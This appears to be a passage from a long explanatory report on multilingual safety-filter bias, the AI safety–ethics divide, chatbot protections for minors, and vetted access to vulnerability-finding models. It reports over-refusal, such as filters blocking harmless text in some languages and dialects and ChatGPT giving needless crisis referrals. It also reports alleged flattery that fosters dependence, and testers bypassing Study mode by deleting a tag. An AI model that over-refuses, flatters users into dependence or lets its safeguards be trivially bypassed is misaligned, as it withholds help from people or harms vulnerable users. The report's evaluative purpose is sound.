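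Zhang and colleagues measured only missed harmful requests, so a model that refused everything in Bengali would have scored perfectly. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, highlights low false positive rates only for filters that catch at least half of the harmful requests, so that filters that block almost nothing don't look good.

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) measured how often filters miss harmful requests and block harmless ones in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. They generated requests set in local situations, about half of them harmful, and three native speakers labelled each one. Nearly half of the dedicated filters did little better than guessing, scoring 53.1% or less on F1, a combined measure of both errors. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while other filters mostly blocked harmless requests. Proprietary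 general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds on the same task.

The researchers also scored how safely a selection of models responded to the requests, from 0 to 100.

| Model | African languages | English | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 |
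| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 43.8 |

The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also an OpenAI model and may have favoured the OpenAI model at the top of the table, but that is unlikely to explain the gaps of over 40 points at the bottom. Weaker models often failed to help with a harmful request only because their answer was garbled, and a simple count of refusals could include these failures as safe behaviour.

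The models with the widest gaps are small and free to download, so people who cannot pay for a leading model are likely to get the worst protection. Azime and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by publishing their data and training a filter small enough to run in places with little computing power. It performs about as well as some models 30 times its size.

### Where the gaps come from

Some of the bias begins with the people who label the training data. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets, telling some of them the dialect or the author's likely race. On a scale from 0 (not offensive to anyone) to 1 (offensive to someone), the average rating for tweets in African American English fell from 0.55 to 0.44 when workers had this information. About three quarters of the workers were white. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a later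 experiment in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to call African American English toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A filter trained on their labels would learn both errors. Such labels also distort the measurement of false positives, because blocking a harmless tweet does not count as an error if annotators wrongly called it abusive.

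The choice of training examples also matters. If a word for a minority appears mostly in abusive messages, a filter can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a similar problem with whole languages in an open-weight filter. For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful examples, so the filter learned to treat any non-Latin script as suspicious. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers corrected this by translating a matching harmless example alongside each harmful one. But when they added too many harmless translations, the filter caught fewer harmful requests in English, so they limited how much each language contributed.

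Poor translation is an obvious suspect for the remaining gaps, but Zhang and colleagues found that it explains little. They borrowed a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each harmful prompt as an exam question:

P(safe answer) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. θ is the model's general safety, and δ is its adjustment for a particular language. β is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ is the added difficulty of the language, and τ is any further difficulty of that prompt in that language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, but severe mistranslations produced some of the largest τ values. Native speakers traced other large values to ideas that did not carry over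 between cultures.

Translation can still harm a filter during training, because developers find it hard to check translations into languages they have little data for. HaloGuard's developers used an AI model to check that translated requests kept their harmful meaning. In an Amharic trial, the model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including manual review, had found accurate, so the developers dropped this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and relied on cruder ones.

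A model may also recognise a harmful request without refusing it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that when models worked in languages with little training data, signs of harmfulness were still detectable inside them, but they refused harmful requests less often. They still answered harmless requests, so a general failure to follow instructions does not explain the gap. Teaching these models more of a language may not be enough if their safety training does not carry over to it.

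Finally, developers often set thresholds using averages across all traffic, which can hide a small group's losses, as Fable 5's average hid those of biologists. If speakers of a dialect send 5% of harmless messages, a filter could block 20% of theirs and 1% of everyone else's and still meet a target of blocking no more than 2% overall.

### Whose harms count as "safety"

Many researchers would classify these experiments as AI ethics rather than AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a dispute behind the two labels. According to the "distraction argument", devoting limited money, talent and attention to unlikely future catastrophes takes them from people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups. On this view, the result is "deferred justice", in which these people have to wait until someone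 has dealt with a speculative danger.

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, also object to how the AI safety field defines catastrophe. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white, wealthy man as representative of all humanity. They argue that AI safety researchers reserve the word "catastrophe" for dangers that would affect him, and call harm to Black people "bias" however severe it is. They also repeat the claim that the AI safety movement has some of its intellectual roots in eugenics, but even if that is true, it is not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

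Defenders of the focus on catastrophe reply that extinction would kill everyone. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once we are all extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said the possibility of digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than discrimination.

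This reply is strong if the risk is substantial, since a catastrophe would also kill the people whom biased filters harm. But it does not show that every additional pound should go to preventing extinction, which depends on how much the money would reduce the risk and what it could achieve elsewhere. Data for a better Hausa filter is probably cheap by the standards of AI research. Roytburg and Miller also describe a "scoping argument" against AI ethics, that engineers cannot easily turn calls for justice into changes to a model. This argument is weak when applied to the experiments on filters, where researchers can express unfairness as two error rates for each group.

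Silva and Oduro measured how far safety and ethics research have separated by using language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers used safety vocabulary to describe racial harm.

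Silva and Oduro's definition of safety produces part of this result. Like company safety policies, it covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so they classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. They acknowledge this and offer three checks that they consider independent of the classification: how often safety papers mention race, which vocabulary authors use for racial harm, and where they publish. The first is less independent than they suggest, because the definition excludes most papers on bias before they count mentions of race. The other two are more convincing. More than half of the race-focused papers appeared at three ethics conferences that publish 2.5% of the total. The study still misses papers that discuss race only in the main text, as well as workshops, preprints and company reports.

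The same figures complicate the distraction argument. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, so ethics research grew alongside safety research, though it might have grown faster without it. Only 28 of the safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most studied how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Research at these conferences focused mainly on the models themselves rather than on catastrophe or the people AI already harms.

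The two fields share problems but rarely work on them together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found common concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance in 3,555 papers, yet 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantively with the other field. In Roytburg and Miller's network of authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Multilingual filters are an obvious place to cooperate, because a filter that misses harmful requests in some languages fails the speakers of those languages and weakens everyone's protection against weapons misuse.

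According to Silva and Oduro, most developers' safety frameworks have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for discrimination. NVIDIA's is an exception, with a mandatory review by an independent ethics committee for "unlawful discrimination at scale." Cohere's framework also covers discriminatory outcomes. Other developers could base a trigger on error rates researchers can already measure, such as a false positive rate several times higher in one language than in English.

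## Chatbot protections for minors and people in distress

Since September 2025, OpenAI has added parental controls, crisis alerts and a system that estimates users' ages to ChatGPT. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, has barred under-18s from open-ended chat. Both companies acted after bereaved families sued them. OpenAI's tests suggest that ChatGPT now answers people in distress better, but outside testers found in September 2026 that several of its protections for teenagers often failed. None of these tests measured whether fewer people came to harm.

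### The deaths and the lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, blaming his death on the company's "deliberate design choices". According to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*, the company responded that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed Raine to hotlines and other help more than 100 times. Even if that count is right, it is weak evidence that crisis referrals work as a guardrail, because a chatbot can refer a user to a hotline and then continue the conversation.

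Adults are at risk too. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Protections that depend on a user's age would not have covered her.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of suppressing safety warnings and marketing a dangerous product to children, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office. State prosecutors had already opened a criminal investigation after reading the chat logs of a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University.

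Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that the company called ChatGPT safe when it was harmful. The states allege that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also say that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent and used flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. A group that had already filed a dozen suits followed the same day with four private suits over alleged harms.

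The states rely on consumer protection law, so the cases may depend less on whether ChatGPT caused a particular death than on whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. New Mexico used this approach to win $942 million from Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with states on industry-wide rules. According to the same article, OpenAI is likely to argue in court that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis before they opened the app. The allegations in all nine state suits remain unproven.

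### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the user's stated age, the age of the account, the times of day it is active and patterns of use. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, also lists the general topics a person talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the system will "default to a safer experience" when the prediction is uncertain.

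If OpenAI's age-prediction system mistakes an adult for a minor, the adult keeps their account but is moved to ChatGPT for Teens, a version launched in August 2026 that limits graphic violence, romantic or sexual roleplay, and content that promotes extreme dieting. The adult receives an email and a prompt to verify their age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Once Persona confirms that the person is 18 or older, OpenAI lifts the limits and stops predicting their age.

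Like any filter, age prediction misses some of the people it is meant to catch and flags others by mistake. Suppose that 10 in every 100 users are minors, and that the system catches 80% of them but misjudges 5% of adults. It would move 8 minors and 4.5 adults into the teen version, so more than a third of the people moved would be adults. These rates are hypothetical because OpenAI's announcement and help page give none. The company has a commercial reason to flag few accounts, since it does not show advertisements to accounts it places in the teen version.

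Parents get some control, but only if they and their teenager both agree to link accounts (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*). A linked parent can set hours when the teenager can't use the app and receive an alert about a possible crisis, but cannot read the conversations. The teenager can unlink at any time, though the parent then receives a notice, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

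In October 2025, Character.AI announced a blunter measure: under-18s would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November and be limited to two hours a day until then. They could still use the characters to make videos and stories. With a ban, the company doesn't have to judge which conversations are dangerous, but it still has to know who is under 18. The ban also takes harmless conversations away from every teenager who answers the age question honestly. Kentucky sued the company anyway in 2026. *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

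### What OpenAI measured in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The company's posts about age prediction and the teen version gave no newer estimate. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the same rate would now mean about 1.5 million people a week. The true figure could differ considerably. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method can greatly change the estimate.

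The company had by then started sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said followed safety guidelines more consistently. It had also retrained its default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It reported three results for suicide and self-harm:

- In real use, answers that fell short of its guidelines became an estimated 65% less common.
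- On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, an automated grader judged 91% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version.
- Clinicians who compared answers found 52% fewer undesirable ones than from the older GPT-4o.

The clinicians' comparison is the most independent of the three, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. They agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time across all the mental health topics they scored. All three results concern the quality of answers, and an answer that follows every guideline can still fail to persuade someone to call for help.

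### What outside testers found in 2026

The most detailed outside evidence comes from *ChatGPT for Teens*, by the American child advocacy group Common Sense Media. The group tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August 2026, shortly before the new version came out, and ran the same prompts again afterwards, for a total of more than 4,000. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a referral to help.

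| Share of answers to those 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The averages combine very different results for different conditions. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, none of which called for them. A teenager who keeps seeing unnecessary referrals may stop reading them.

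Clinicians judged much of the advice sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT refused to help a 13-year-old persona hide signs of an eating disorder and repeatedly told her to speak to her mother and a doctor. It also refused every request for explicitly romantic or sexual roleplay. But it asked far fewer questions, such as whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Nearly every answer to the 201 prompts contained a question before the launch, compared with 13% afterwards.

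OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not be what made the answers worse. The testers also did not measure how often their raters agreed. The three-point drop in referrals of any kind could easily be noise, but the drop in hotline referrals for depression is too large to dismiss as noise.

Parental alerts performed poorly in Common Sense Media's tests. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parents, wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and received no alerts. The wider tests produced four alerts, all on two accounts with weeks of such conversations. The two alerts before the launch took three hours and three days, while the two after it came within an hour. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of a message. OpenAI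 said instead that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the accounts that produced no alerts had been linked for longer, so this delay cannot explain every failure, but four alerts from two accounts are weak evidence for Common Sense Media's explanation.

Age prediction never took effect in the tests. Over seven days, testers posing as young teenagers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. ChatGPT acknowledged that the user was 13, yet the accounts stayed in the adult version. A longer test might have triggered the system, since it also considers patterns over time. Still, a user saying they are 13 is about the clearest evidence such a system could get, and OpenAI had said that teenagers who state their age would automatically be moved out of the adult version.

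Common Sense Media rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe. The group campaigns for stricter rules but does not always oppose OpenAI. In January 2026, the two had jointly backed a California ballot proposal to require age checks and ban advertising aimed at children.

### What California's SB 243 requires

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, approved in October 2025, applies to chatbots that can serve as social companions. An operator must have and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is artificial.

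*California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, reproduced by ETO AGORA, places further duties on an operator that knows a user is a minor. The operator must tell the minor that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

The word "knows" creates a loophole. A company that never asks users' ages can say it knows of few minors, while one that builds an age predictor takes on duties toward the minors it identifies. The tests of ChatGPT raise a harder case, since it is unclear whether a company legally "knows" that a user is 13 if the user has told the chatbot so and it has replied accordingly. The break reminder has a similar weakness because the law requires it only for "continuing" interactions. Testers saw no reminders from ChatGPT during three-hour sessions split across several chats, and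 an operator could argue that each new chat restarts the count toward a reminder.

From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, including how many crisis referrals they made, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. These reports will be the first regular public data on such safeguards in California, but a count of referrals won't be enough to tell whether the safeguards work. The count would rise if more users were in distress, if the chatbot detected distress better, or if it started giving hotline numbers to people who were only asking about ADHD. The state would also need to know how many people followed a referral, which is hard to find out without intruding on their privacy.

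### Who loses when chatbots withhold support

Altman told Politico in October 2026 that society should tolerate "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers and the agency it gives people. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, answered, "we refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Choosing between these positions requires evidence of what the benefits are and who receives them.

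Some people turn to chatbots because they lack other care. In a 2025 survey of 499 American adults with a mental health condition who had used language models, about half used them for mental health support. Of those, 90% gave accessibility as a reason and 70% gave affordability, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. These users would lose more than people who have a therapist if a chatbot ended every conversation about depression with a hotline number.

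Controlled trials suggest that a chatbot designed for therapy can help adults. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults four weeks with Therabot, built by clinicians and engineers at Dartmouth College, and put another 104 on a waiting list. The participants had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. At four and eight weeks, symptoms had fallen more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group. The difference was 0.85–0.90 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) for depression, 0.79–0.84 for anxiety and 0.63–0.82 for eating disorders.

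Those are large effects, but people on a waiting list know that they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better. An older trial with a tougher comparison found smaller effects. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017), in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, gave 70 people aged 18 to 28 either a scripted chatbot called Woebot or an e-book on depression. After two weeks, Woebot's users scored 0.44 standard deviations better on depression than the e-book group, and the groups did not differ on anxiety.

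Neither trial included minors, and staff monitored Therabot's conversations and stepped in when they saw a danger. The results therefore do not justify unsupervised therapy from a general chatbot, especially for teenagers, but they are evidence against a rule that treats all emotional support from software as harmful. Safer designs also exist. In Common Sense Media's tests of therapy apps made for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

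### Three trials of AI tutors

OpenAI argues for admitting teenagers largely on educational grounds. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity, and compares shutting them out to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18. But using ChatGPT for learning does not mean that teenagers learn from it, and three randomised trials published in 2026 gave very different results.

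The best result came from Sierra Leone, where teachers led pupils in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a study of the company's own product, found that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. Stronger students gained the most, so a programme like this could help Sierra Leone catch up with richer countries but leave weaker students further behind their classmates.

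*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that the practice software Khan Academy produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, with or without an AI tutor. Students who had the tutor seldom used it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university. Sections with access to an AI tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than other sections of the same course.

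The trials involved different pupils, subjects and software, so they cannot show why their results differed. But they do show that giving students a tutor is not enough to make them learn more, let alone benefit equally. The Sierra Leone pupils had a teacher organising the work, which a company cannot provide by opening its app to teenagers.

ChatGPT's Study mode, a learning guardrail that offers hints instead of solutions, is easy to avoid. Parents can schedule it for certain hours, but Common Sense Media's testers got round the schedule by deleting a short tag from the message box, after which ChatGPT completed every assignment. In 80 runs with Study mode off, a new reminder suggested it 91% of the time, but ChatGPT still completed every assignment, compared with about 80% before the launch. Pupils will probably get more from Study mode with a parent beside them than alone, although OpenAI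 presents it as help for students who have nobody at home to ask.

### Privacy and exclusion

When OpenAI announced its plans, it conceded that age checks are "a privacy compromise for adults" but called the tradeoff worthwhile, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults whom the system misjudged objected to handing over more personal data to correct the company's mistake. Adults who don't want software to study their habits face the same problem, because they have to verify with Persona to opt out.

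OpenAI replies that Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. An adult whom the age predictor mistakes for a minor can stay in the teen version without verifying, although OpenAI may send some accounts a separate notice requiring verification. Quick deletion limits the harm from a leak, but users have to trust both companies to keep the promise, and people tell chatbots things they would not want linked to their passports.

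Age checks can also exclude adults. Users can verify their age with an ID, such as a passport or driving licence, or in many countries with a selfie. An adult who can do neither, or who fears showing papers to any company, stays under the teen limits. This matters little for most purposes, but it matters more to an adult writing about violence or their own self-harm, because the teen version restricts both subjects. Some groups may also be affected more than others if the age predictor misjudges them more often, as content filters do with some dialects. OpenAI could address this concern by publishing its error rates by country, language and age group.

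Parental alerts raise a privacy problem for teenagers. One persona in the Common Sense Media tests was a 14-year-old who wrote that her abusive father would hurt her if he found out. A faster alert might save another child but endanger one in her position. OpenAI limits the detail in its alerts, but that does not help when any alert to the parent is dangerous. A plan that let a trained person choose to alert another trusted adult or a crisis service instead would protect such a child better, but it would require hiring enough people to make those decisions quickly.

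## Vetted access to AI that can find software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, and said it would not release it to the public. It gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything as capable. About 150 more organisations joined in June, and since October security professionals with a paid account have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. OpenAI runs a similar scheme, which opened to individuals months earlier. The models have found flaws much faster than people have fixed them, and as a result much of the promised protection has yet to reach the public.

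### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to do things like steal data or take over a machine. An exploit is the code that does this. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits used to take rare skill. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost entirely without human guidance.

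One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

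A report that helps a maintainer fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. Filtering is difficult because defenders often need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

The restriction could only give defenders a temporary head start. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards or even publish them for anyone to download. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called the same period a "defender's window". The policy's benefit depends on how many flaws people fix in that time, so the number fixed is a better test of the policy than the number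 found.

### From 50 organisations to about 200

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

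By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Outsiders cannot check the total of 10,000, because partners keep the details secret until users have had time to update. Anthropic's scan of over 1,000 open-source projects gives some idea of how accurate such counts are. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of its findings in that scan as serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as serious ones. If the partners' total was based on the model's own ratings, a similar correction would reduce it to about 6,200, which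 is still a very large number for the first weeks of a project.

The June expansion brought in organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for software whose failure would do the most damage, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it said that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, the roughly 200 partners were about one in a thousand of those who would need them.

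### Protection for people who never had access

The best argument that a short list of vetted users can be fair is that most software contains code somebody else wrote, so repairing a flaw in shared code also protects people who aren't on the list. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Repairing it protected people who had never heard of wolfSSL or Anthropic. Anthropic also reported a serious flaw in DHIS2, the open-source system that health ministries in many low- and middle-income countries use to manage health data, and patients in those countries gain more from that repair than they would from an account with Anthropic.

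However, someone has to write each patch, and every organisation that runs the software then has to install it. Anthropic (2026) tracks its reports of flaws in open-source software on a public dashboard, and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
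| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Many of the November reports were recent, which makes the patched share look worse than it is, so the older reports are a fairer test. Anthropic had made 1,596 reports by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws from that group, at least 967 of the reports still had no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic's policy normally allows 90 days before it publishes a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and some reports are false alarms. But outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the gap.

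There are too few people to review and patch the flaws. By November, Claude models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and by May some had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them more time to design patches. Companies that paid for Claude Security, a tool for scanning their own code, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after its public beta launch, while the open-source projects had 97 known patches in total. The flaws may have differed in severity, but the companies also had staff who could change the code without waiting for anyone else.

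A patch protects only those who install it, and Anthropic warns that its count of fixes does not show how widely users have installed them. A health ministry with two technicians may take months to update DHIS2. Meanwhile, attackers can use the published patch to work out what was wrong with the old version. Organisations that update late are therefore in greater danger until they do, and they are often the ones with the least money.

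Few outsiders have checked these results. In June, the security firm VulnCheck noticed that Anthropic claimed 88 security advisories while its public ledger had stayed at 27 fixed vulnerabilities for nearly three weeks. The ledger was also missing a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, the only one in the original Glasswing report with a public identification number. That flaw now appears on the dashboard, so slow publication explains at least some of the discrepancy.

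### Credits for maintainers and access to results only

In August, Anthropic offered $35 million in Claude credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the grants will support patches for live vulnerabilities, automated scanning and patching, and designs that resist whole classes of attack. The company planned to start with a few large grants. Credits can pay for Claude to draft or test a patch, but not for a volunteer to take a week off work to review one. The $4 million in donations was much smaller but could pay for people's time.

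Anthropic also began to offer customers the results of its restricted model without giving them direct access. Customers on its Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scan code they own. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, which a person must approve, but they cannot instruct Mythos to write an exploit. Security companies can build similar products, so a hospital may benefit through software it already buys.

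This arrangement could protect more organizations than a longer list of partners would, because Anthropic does not have to trust every hospital with a powerful hacking tool. But it helps only those who can afford the product, and it is less useful to researchers who need to test an attack.

### The Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October, Anthropic opened its most capable models to a much larger group. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) had covered only the Opus and Sonnet models, at a single level of access. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

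| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
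| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of experience in security testing | Also authority to test critical systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not permit |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, new access keys at least weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
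| Approved users | No default limit; one for an individual account | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier, so the government helps decide whether a foreign company may use the least restricted version. Members of Project Glasswing move into this tier. Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access, since staff do not normally need to attack a power grid to defend it.

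No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or physical damage, and the biology filter stays on for approved users. Anthropic keeps participants' data to look for misuse, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login and rule out long-lived access keys. These requirements matter because a criminal who steals an approved account would get the access that vetting is meant to prevent.

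Free accounts do not qualify. A volunteer on the cheapest paid plan can apply for Defense Access, but must buy credits on top of the subscription to use Mythos. Independent researchers cannot move up to Red Team Access, however skilled they are, because that tier is for organisations.

A small testing firm can qualify for access with a single credential in its own name, such as recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Without one, it needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Accepting credit for a real discovery is the fairest of these rules, since a tiny firm can earn it through skill. The controls on devices and networks are harder for small firms to meet because they must spread the cost over fewer staff.

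### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI gave individuals access sooner. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By mid-April, a week after Anthropic announced its small group of partners, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) explains that the company was relying less on limiting what a model could do and more on checking who was using it. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because the two companies were offering different models.

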